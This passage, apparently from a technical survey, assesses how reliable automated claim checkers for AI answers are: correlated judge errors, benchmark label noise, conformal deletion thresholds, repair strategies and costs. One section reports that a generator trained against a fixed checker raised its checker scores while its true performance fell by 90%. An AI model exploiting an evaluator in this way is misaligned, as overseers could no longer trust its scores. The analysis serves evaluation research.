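This depends on the votes only through the ratio Fₖ/Tₖ. Extra votes therefore lower the ceiling when

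Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

They do harm when they raise the false accept rate by a larger factor than the true accept rate, so a rise in the false accept rate is not enough by itself.

Iyengar tested this using verdicts from eight AI judges, with each vote cast by a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the true accept rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The false accept rate rose by a larger factor, 1.052, from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the condition for harm held. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges had voted to accept, and more votes could only make those answers less likely to be rejected. But using nine votes changed the share of problems solved by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

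On GPQA, taking the majority of nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 points with four sampled answers and by 4.8 points with 64. The judges' errors varied more on these questions, so the majority could correct them. Testing the judges on a small labelled sample would show whether their errors vary enough for voting to help before anyone adopts nine votes.

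Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences for entailment, the relation that claim checkers look for. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gave the panel the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

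The estimate may be too pessimistic for everyday claims. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed and counted the majority label as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. Identifying the best judge requires labeled examples, and a user without any may still do better with a panel than with a judge chosen at random. However, even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

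Shared errors are common on factual questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

On other tasks, checkers make more varied mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an AI agent's work met written requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The models differed in strictness, with GPT-5.4 often treating optional conditions in coding tasks as mandatory. Even at 16% overlap, the errors may not be fully independent. If overlap is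 the share of a pair's combined errors that both models made, two checkers with independent errors that are each wrong 15% of the time would overlap by about 8%.

### Selecting and training against a fixed checker

A checker's accuracy on ordinary answers can overstate its accuracy on the answers that reach the user, because selection favours whatever the checker scores too highly. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, first work this out for a simple case. Suppose that answers' true quality G and the checker's score P both follow standard bell curves, with a correlation of ρ. If a system draws N answers and picks the one with the highest score, then

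expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × expected highest score among the N

A checker with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provides half the improvement of a perfect one. In this model, more samples always help, though more slowly when the checker is weaker, but with real checkers a larger sample can make the choice worse.

The demonstration used short programs made from six arithmetic operations. A program's true score was the fraction of eight test cases it got right. The fixed checker was a simple statistical model that used only the program's length and which operations appeared, alone and in pairs. With one candidate, the average true score was 0.08. Picking the best of 2,048 candidates by running them raised it to 0.83. With the fixed checker choosing instead, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the score the checker assigned kept rising.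 In a larger test with a richer set of programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling.

This can happen even when no model tries to deceive the checker. Reddy M and Karmakar also prompted a language model to write code that would win over an AI judge, but this didn't raise the judge's scores. But by searching through ordinary, honest attempts, they found programs whose scores exceeded their true results by 0.53. A stronger judge held up significantly better than a weak one as the number of candidates grew, which counts against using a very small checker to choose from a very large sample.

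Training a generator to score well with a fixed checker applies the same pressure more strongly. In one small experiment, the checker's scores for the generator's outputs rose during training, while the generator's real performance, measured by running its programs, fell by 90%. Real performance was six times as high as with the fixed checker when the checker was refitted during training, using execution results for 10% of the outputs. Developers who train a generator against a checker should therefore use a different one for the final check, because the errors that remain after training tend to be those the first checker accepts.

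## How far can the measured accuracy of checkers be trusted?

A checker's published score shows how often its verdicts match labels that people gave to the same claims, and some of those labels are wrong. Let a be the checker's true accuracy on a two-way test and e the share of wrong labels. If the checker's errors and the label errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

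If 10% of the labels are wrong, a checker that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%, and a perfect one scores only 90%. Label errors that are independent of the checkers' errors thus lower the scores of good checkers and narrow the gaps between them. But if a checker has learned the habits of the annotators who labeled the test data, its errors are not independent of theirs, and it can score higher than a more accurate checker.

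### How people label claims

Annotators usually compare an answer with its source and either judge each sentence or mark the unsupported words. For the TRIVIA+ benchmark, they labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and both supported and supplementary sentences counted as faithful. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, according to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). The project then removed the weakest annotators and used the majority label from three annotators. If three annotators were each right 77% of the time and made errors independently, their majority label would be right about 87% of the time.

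Some claims have no clear answer. If the water utility's review puts repair costs at $3.58 million, one annotator may accept "Repairs cost $3.6 million" and another may reject it. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such cases in 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact:

1. Four large models judged every claim. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
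2. Three AI judges examined the models' explanations, leaving 344 claims with a persuasive case against the label.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these claims.

Two reviewers decided that 117 labels were wrong, 159 claims were ambiguous, and the models were at fault in the other 68 cases. They agreed on only 52.4% of the claims before a second round of review. The most common cause of ambiguity was a source that gave incomplete or indirect information. In one news summary, the verdict depended on whether the annotator knew that "Red Devils" means Manchester United.

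Wrong and ambiguous labels make up about 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered out claims that looked unverifiable, balanced the two labels, and left most labels unreviewed.

Many of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". The sample from LLM-AggreFact's CNN summaries had 47 unsupported claims before the review and 21 afterwards. The number fell from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample, but only from 50 to 43 in the RAGTruth sample. Current checkers do much worse on the CNN summaries and ExpertQA than on RAGTruth, so some of their apparent false accepts on those first two datasets are probably correct verdicts.

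The table shows macro-F1 for the five checkers that ranked highest with the original labels.

| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels, without ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

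Label errors can change the ranking of models with similar accuracy, but this comparison favored large models. The researchers reviewed a label only if a large model's verdict differed from it, so they could not correct a wrong label when only MiniCheck's verdict differed. They excluded from the ranking the four models used to select claims for review, but o1 probably reasons much like them.

Rao and colleagues found a similar level of disagreement when they built ThinknCheck's training set. They dropped the claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, about 21% of LLM-AggreFact's development split. They didn't investigate which side was wrong, so the 21% is not an estimate of label error.

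### What RAGTruth counts as an error

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues had annotators mark individual words and passages, so anyone judging a whole response has to decide how much marked text makes it bad. Most researchers count a response as bad if any passage is marked, however short. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 67% of 1,959 responses from Mistral 7B are bad by that rule, but only 32% are if at least a tenth of the tokens must be marked, and 8% if at least a quarter must be.

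The annotators also seem to have missed many small errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a re-annotation that changed 1,546 responses, 676 of which had no marked passage in the original. In one, the illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew according to the source, but the response gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Under the original labels, flagging this error would count as a false alarm. The largest group of added passages, 39%, were unsupported generalisations, some of which may have been marked because the re-annotation was stricter, not because the original annotators had missed them.

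Godbole and Jia found that five checkers all reported more errors in RAGTruth than the annotators had. They treat this as a fault in the checkers, but the annotators may have missed some of those errors.

According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), six older models wrote the responses in RAGTruth: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from June 2023, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) raises the concern that newer models may make subtler errors than those in test sets older than RAGTruth, and this concern now applies to RAGTruth too. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that errors from stronger generators were much harder to catch.

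Replacing the human annotators with a model makes it easier to add newer generators, but the labels then contain that model's mistakes. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to label responses from three more recent small models. An audit of 90 responses found that most of the 220 marked passages were real errors, and that the annotator's main fault was marking too much. A checker that is strict in the same way as Qwen2.5-32B would have an advantage on this version.

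### Advantages that real use doesn't offer

Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on a benchmark's development data. Such training can raise a model's score on the benchmark even when no test claims appear in the training set, because the model can learn the benchmark's topics, writing style and labelling habits. A company checking its own documents would benefit less, unless it also trained the model on its own labelled examples.

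Choosing a threshold for each dataset has a similar effect. On Yang and Huang's hardest questions, their system's accuracy ranged from 67% to almost 84% depending only on the threshold. They chose theirs using separate data and reported 82.7%, slightly below the best value, as one would expect. If they had chosen it using the test questions, as Cheung did with the staff handbook, they could have reported almost 84%.

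Synthetic errors make labels more certain, because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. Yang and Huang had DeepSeek-V3 write the wrong answers for their benchmark, and human reviewers found no factual fault in the 1,173 they checked. But a checker can learn to recognise one model's way of making errors, which may be why the InFi-Check models lost most of their lead on human-labelled errors.

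A trained checker can also look good because the large models it is compared with were poorly prompted. Many comparisons give large models only a bare instruction. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 83.3 to 87.3 and o1's from 85.4 to 88.7.

### How rankings change between tests

The table ranks five checkers on four tests, using Yang and Huang's results. HHEM is a small entailment model, and TrueTeacher is an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. The tests use different measures, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

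| Checker | HotpotQA-Derived | RAGTruth | HaluBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck, 770M | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| HHEM | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Provenance | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AlignScore, 355M | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Some of these rankings mean little because the scores were close to trivial baselines. On HotpotQA-Derived, the bottom three checkers were all within three points of guessing. On RAGTruth, flagging every response would give an F1 of about 52, and every checker except MiniCheck was within three points of that.

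Other changes in rank are too large to be noise. Seo and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with 12 general models that were given no worked examples. MiniCheck came third of the 13 on claims from LLM-AggreFact and last on CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and structured records. Rankings also change between the datasets within LLM-AggreFact. On the November leaderboard, Clef had the second-highest average, but on RAGTruth it came fifth among the six models with the highest averages.

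Two checkers with the same score can also make opposite errors. On ExpertQA, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had nearly the reverse rates. On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated by 12 points how much room the summarising models had to improve, and MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.

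### Figures that should raise suspicion

On a two-way test, a score far below 50% usually means that something went wrong. For example, the verdict-only version of ThinknCheck had a balanced accuracy of 21.7% on SciFact. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 78.3%, well above the full model's 64.7%. Swapped labels, or unreadable outputs counted as errors, are more likely explanations than a model that learned to give wrong verdicts.

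The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 50.0% on the same test, the same as a checker that always gives one verdict. On 90 SciFact claims selected by Seo and colleagues, it had a macro-F1 of 88.7 with the original labels. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a checker that always gives one verdict can't score above about 33 on macro-F1 when the labels are balanced. MiniCheck can evidently judge at least some of these claims, so ThinknCheck's 14.7-point lead may come from how Rao and colleagues ran MiniCheck.

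Yang and Huang report an accuracy of 43.7% for GPT-3.5 on their two-way benchmark, where guessing would score about 50%. With 72,391 examples, chance would move a guesser's score by only about 0.2 points, so bad luck can't explain the shortfall. The cause may be a formatting fault, or the invented answers may have looked more convincing to GPT-3.5 than the real ones. GPT-4o scored 81.2% on the same benchmark, so the labels can't be badly wrong throughout.

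On the 159 ambiguous claims, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 when scored against the original labels. This is probably because Seo and colleagues chose only claims whose labels a large model's output contradicted.

It also helps to check totals against their parts. On RAGTruth, Yang and Huang's system has a recall of 82.1% for question answering, 42.4% for descriptions and 67.2% for summaries. The other rows of their table imply that these tasks contain about 17%, 61% and 22% of the bad responses, so overall recall should be

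0.17 × 82.1 + 0.61 × 42.4 + 0.22 × 67.2 ≈ 55%

The reported total is 69.0%. The same calculation gives the right totals for other systems, so either this total or one of the task scores is wrong. If the task scores are right, the system's overall F1 is about 55, not the reported 72.2, and the system is hardly better than one that flags everything.

*Verifying the Verifiers* has a similar slip. Its main text gives o1 an overall score of 88.7, but the scores it lists for four groups of claims average about 84. The group scores in the appendix do average 88.7, so those are the ones to use.

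### Verdicts that outlast their evidence

A checker can get the right verdict without using the source, because it may already know the fact. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by removing evidence. The checker reads a claim and a document, answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and lists the sentences it relied on. They delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds. If aᵣ is the accuracy after round r, measured against the original label, then

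share of accuracy kept = aᵣ / a₀

A checker that relies on the document should soon switch to "not enough information", and the share should fall to about zero. The table shows results on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

| Checker | Accuracy with the full document | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
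| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

A checker may reasonably keep its verdict after the first deletion, since the document may still contain other good evidence. Keeping it after four deletions is much harder to justify. The checker trained with ordinary fine-tuning was one of the two most accurate, but it was by far the least responsive to the deletions.

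Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence mainly to remembered facts, but their choice of training data may also explain it. They left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the ordinary fine-tuned model had no training examples of that answer and may have learned to always choose one of the other two.

Training on documents with the evidence removed solved the problem on FEVER, but on claims about climate change it gave lower accuracy with the full evidence than ordinary fine-tuning did (75% versus 84%). Deng and colleagues didn't test specialised checkers such as MiniCheck, so it's unclear from this work whether those have the same fault.

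A test built on Wikipedia can therefore overstate how well a checker will do on private documents. A checker that partly relied on memory in the test can't do so for the water utility's repair costs, which no model has memorized. If it also tends to give definite verdicts, it might accept a claim about a page it was never given.

### Replication and a sound test

The evidence for inference-time methods built around the generator has similar problems. Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, reviewed earlier tests of such methods and found that the benchmarks and models varied widely. They then tested six methods, including majority voting and debate between models, and found that methods that substantially improved weak models often did not improve better ones.

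According to *TMLR*, a summary from the research group UVA SRG, each of the six methods lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark. Only two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and a document-merging task, showed an average gain for every method. A published gain on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that a method will help on other tasks. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* reports a similar problem with prompting techniques, based on replication experiments with seven models.

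A sound test of a checker for the utility's reports would have these parts:

1. The answers come from the generator now in use and concern documents like the real ones.
2. Two people label each claim independently and a third resolves disagreements. Ambiguous claims get their own category.
3. The researchers choose the prompt and threshold on one set of documents and measure accuracy on another.
4. The comparison includes accepting everything, rejecting everything, and a strong general model with worked examples in its prompt.
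5. The results give true and false accept rates with their uncertainty, and the number of unusable outputs.
6. For some claims, the researchers delete the supporting passages and check that the verdict changes.

The test also has to include enough bad claims. If a checker rejects all n independent bad claims, its false accept rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 bad claims. If 5% of the generator's claims are bad, people would have to label around 6,000 claims to find that many. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* makes the same point about failure rates near 0.001%, where ordinary sampling requires too many samples to be practical. Labelling only the claims that the checker flags would take much less work, but it would miss every bad claim that the checker accepts.

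## What should happen when a checker flags a claim?

A flag makes an answer more reliable only if the system or the reader responds to it usefully. The best response depends partly on what share of flags are correct.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. It flags 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right, and a flagged claim is still more likely to be supported than not. Of the 865 claims that pass, 10 are unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

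The same checker's flags would be more reliable with a worse generator. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, 67% of the flags would be right, but 5.3% of the claims that passed would be unsupported.

### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measured this on RAGTruth answers that a detector had already flagged. A 32-billion-parameter model gave each claim a support score between 0 and 1, and the researchers compared these scores with human labels for 6,921 claims, 17% of which were unsupported. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

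| Flag claims scoring below | Unsupported claims caught | Good claims flagged | Flags that are right | Unsupported share of claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 79% | 19% | 46% | 5.2% |
| 0.50 | 86% | 27% | 40% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 39% | 33% | 3.0% |

Moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 adds about 5 false alarms for each extra error caught. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.90 adds about 11, so the second move is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. That depends on the action. A reader who rechecks a page loses a minute, while a system that deletes a good claim loses a fact. (Some of these false alarms are probably real errors, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many small ones.)

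One threshold may not suit every task. At a threshold of 0.50, the system flagged 50% of the claims in question answering but 34% of those in summaries. Readers who see too many warnings can also learn to ignore them. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that compares claims in an answer with claims in research papers, uses a permissive threshold partly for this reason.

### Deleting or changing the claim

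Deleting flagged claims reliably removes the errors among them, but it also removes every good claim that the checker wrongly flags. In the first example, the system would delete 95 good claims along with 40 bad ones.

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion with two less drastic repairs on 916 flagged answers. One replaced the claim with a passage from the source, and the other had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the claim. If the result of either repair failed a second check, the simpler methods were used instead. Language models then judged whether the repaired answers still contained errors.

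| Repair | Text kept | Still faulty, by Qwen2.5-32B | Still faulty, by Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Delete | 64% | 54% | 65% |
| Replace with source text | 75% | 62% | 69% |
| Rewrite | 80% | 65% | 71% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. A third judge gave the same ranking but found errors in at least 94% of the answers under every condition. Before any repair, the three judges found errors in 74% to 98% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Deletion also has an advantage on this measure, because shorter answers contain less for a judge to flag. The researchers didn't measure whether the repaired answers were still useful.

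Of the 176 answers with no annotated error, the system changed 83.5%. Deletion removed a quarter of their text on average.

When a claim is partly right, rewriting it can keep the correct part, which deletion would remove. One answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing a claim with a different one sometimes failed badly. In one case, a sentence about a restaurant's menu replaced a claim about its ambiance.

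The system can also make the claim less specific. If the checker rejects "Repairs cost $6.3 million", the system could replace it with "Repairs cost several million dollars", which the water utility's review supports. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) tested this on a large set of long factual answers. The share of supported claims rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the answers kept 94% of their specific content by the paper's measure. Dropping doubtful claims gave almost the same share of supported claims (98.8%) but a lower combined score for support and detail.

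### Deleting until a chosen error rate holds

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a deletion threshold that limits the error rate. Their method, conformal factuality, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set limits and assumes little about the model. The user chooses α, the largest acceptable share of answers that still contain a wrong claim after deletion.

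1. The generator answers n typical requests. The system splits the answers into claims, and people label each claim as right or wrong.
2. A checker, or any other scoring method, gives each claim a score.
3. For each answer, the system finds r, the lowest threshold that removes every wrong claim. If the only wrong claim scored 0.62, r is just above 0.62.
4. The system sorts the n values of r from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the deletion threshold.
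5. In each new answer, the system deletes the claims that score below the threshold and joins the others into a text.

With 50 labelled answers and α = 20%, k is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41. A new answer has its own unknown r. If it comes from the same source as the other 50, its r is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions in the sorted list. The probability that it is no higher than the 41st value is therefore 41/51, or 80.4%. In general,

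P(no wrong claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because a poor scorer leads to a higher threshold and more deletions. But the number of labelled answers limits how high the guarantee can be. With 50, it can't exceed about 98% (50/51) unless the method deletes everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 requests from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other samples, and deleted those that scored low. For biographies, deleting around half of the claims raised the share of answers with no wrong claim from about 25% to about 80%. For mathematics problems, deleting only about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

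The guarantee assumes the new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning nothing about their order or origin sets them apart. A new generator or a different kind of document can violate this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so a system could meet an 80% target with 95% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a later extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for subgroups of requests.

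The 80% is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers, so a threshold chosen from one small set may fall short of it. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose the threshold on half of their data and tested it on the other half, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of that variation probably came from testing on only 25 answers.

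In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. They set the threshold using claims from GPT-4, then applied it to claims from other models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially for mathematics and when the target was high. Replacing some of the good claims with plausible false ones also broke the guarantee. Including enough false claims in the calibration data restored it but left many more answers empty.

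An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no wrong claim. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough information to answer the question. A system can screen out requests that look different from the calibration data, but no screen can detect every shift away from that data, as *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) acknowledges for a related method.

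Deleting a flagged claim can also break an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the original definition of factuality tests each claim separately against the truth. A mathematical solution can therefore meet that definition even if a step that the remaining steps depend on has been deleted.

### Returning the flag to the generator

Regeneration can keep content that deletion would lose, but every false alarm sends the generator a correct claim to rewrite. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured the resulting harm in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines from memory. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against five retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims up to three times. The researchers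 ran each of four retrieval methods three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker rejected in the first round, and a doctor confirmed the real errors. Only 47% of the rejected claims were real errors. Another 39% agreed with the guidelines, and the rest followed another source or a different edition.

Many of these flags concerned the same claim in different runs. Grouping them left 59 distinct errors and 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 errors and weakened another 8 into more defensible claims. It also turned 15 of the 75 good claims into errors.

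At these rates, regeneration in the first example would correct or weaken about 31 of the 40 flagged errors and spoil 19 of the 95 good claims that were also flagged. The share of unsupported claims would fall only from 5% to 3.8%, whereas deleting the flagged claims would reduce it to 1.2%. Regeneration therefore needs a checker with few false alarms, or at least a generator that is allowed to reject a flag.

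Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure covers only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. Rewriting had introduced 17 of these 49 errors. The doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 of 14,274, compared with the 49 errors among rejected claims. The five errors in the sample were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

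More precise feedback seems to help a little. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), telling the generator that its answer contained an error turned 29 of 450 outputs from bad to good. Pointing to the suspicious words raised this to 36. The same detector gave the feedback and counted the improvements, but human annotators also found fewer bad outputs with the more precise feedback (56% against 62%).

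If the system rewrites a flagged claim, it should also check the rewrite. Mulakkayala and colleagues checked each rewrite for names, dates and numbers that were missing from the source, then scored the claim again. They accepted only 913 of 1,686 proposed rewrites. Ideally a different checker checks the rewrite, because repeated rewriting can produce a wrong claim that the first checker accepts.

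### Asking a larger model or a person

A larger model can review the flags before the system acts on them. Masimov and colleagues gave all 606 rejected claims to GPT-5.4, with the same passages. It confirmed the rejection of 82% of the claims that were real errors, but also of 48% of the claims that agreed with the guidelines. Real errors made up 61% of the flags it confirmed, compared with 47% of all the flags.

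At those rates, a second review would cut the 95 false alarms in the first example to about 46. It would also release 7 of the 40 real errors, raising the unsupported share of the claims that pass from 1.2% to 1.8%. A second review is worthwhile if the next step is rewriting, but not if missed errors would do serious harm. GPT-5.4 was reviewing answers it had written itself, so a large model from another family might have released fewer errors.

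Disagreement between the two models can help a person decide which claims to check. GPT-5.4 also reviewed 300 claims that the small checker had accepted, and disputed 11 of them. The doctor found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims on which the models agreed. These numbers are small, but the difference is large enough that it is sensible to check disputed claims first.

A person who sees a machine's verdict before forming their own may adopt it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI assessment. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

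The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI's suggestions, and they were less likely to fix an error when doing so took extra work. A reviewer should therefore get the claim and the relevant passage together. Ideally, the reviewer should also give a verdict before seeing the checker's.

### Warning the reader

Marking the suspicious sentences keeps the whole answer and lets the reader decide what to trust. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* with 12 people who answered quiz questions about fictional company documents. The participants saw an AI-written response, which often contained one or two planted errors, and could open the documents to check it.

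| What the reader saw | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and short explanations | 86.9% |

The participants tended to rank the explanations as most useful, but accuracy was no higher with them. They also opened the documents less often, about 9 times per 20 responses instead of 12, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

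These results come from an unusually good checker. It flagged all 104 faulty sentences and 19 of the 501 good ones, so 85% of its flags were right. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the responses. Accuracy was 78.6% on the responses with reversed labels and 90.0% on the rest. The two halves used different questions, so this is only preliminary evidence that wrong labels remove the benefit.

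Marking some claims may also make people trust the unmarked ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of showing factuality scores made participants trust the model more on average, but people who had initially thought the response was accurate came to trust it less.

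None of these experiments measured how often readers overlook an error because it is unmarked. But in the first example, a reader who checks only the 135 flagged claims will miss all 10 errors among the other 865. An interface could reduce this risk by stating the measured error rate for unmarked claims, which is about 1 in 87 in this example.

### Declining to answer

Withholding the whole answer prevents harm from a wrong one, but also loses any correct answer that the checker rejects. In Iyengar's software tests, the checker rejected about 23% of the correct repairs, so filtering a single attempt cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

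When a wrong repair and no repair both count as failures, filtering a single attempt can never help. Iyengar's planning method therefore used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

The comparison changes if a wrong repair does harm. The filter lost 7.4 correct repairs per 100 problems. If it also blocked half of the 67.5 wrong ones, it would be worth using whenever the harm from a wrong repair is more than about 22% of the benefit from a correct one.

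Declining to answer is especially wasteful for long answers, because each additional claim is another chance for a false alarm. In the tests in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, withholding whole answers kept 63% of the specific content, while making doubtful claims less specific kept 94%. Declining makes more sense when the context doesn't contain the answer. If someone asks what the utility's repairs will cost next year and the review gives no forecast, a rewrite can't supply a supported figure.

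## What does checking cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Checking an answer can cost far more than writing it. If an answer has n claims and the system compares each with m chunks of text, then

cost = n × m × (r × price per token read + w × price per token written)

where r and w are the numbers of tokens that one check reads and writes. Each of the short biographies that *MiniCheck* cites, with up to 41 facts and five documents per fact, needs 130 to 205 checks. Suppose that each check reads 600 tokens (a passage, the claim and some instructions) and writes a 5-token verdict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so checking one biography with this model would cost between $0.65 and $1.03. Writing the biography takes about 200 tokens, or $0.008. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5 per million tokens, according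 to Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, and would do the same checks for $0.08 to $0.13.

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so reasoning quickly becomes the largest expense. If Fable wrote 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, 205 checks would cost about $3.50.

### Paying for the same text once

Most of the tokens in those 205 checks are repeated passages. If the same five documents serve every fact, the system can put all 41 facts into one request per document. Five requests of about 1,200 tokens each would cost less than $0.10 with Fable, down from $1.03. *MiniCheck* tested this approach with GPT-4 on summaries of interviews and council meetings. Judging all the sentences of a summary in one call cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 and changed balanced accuracy by less than a point. The saving disappears when a search finds different documents for each fact.

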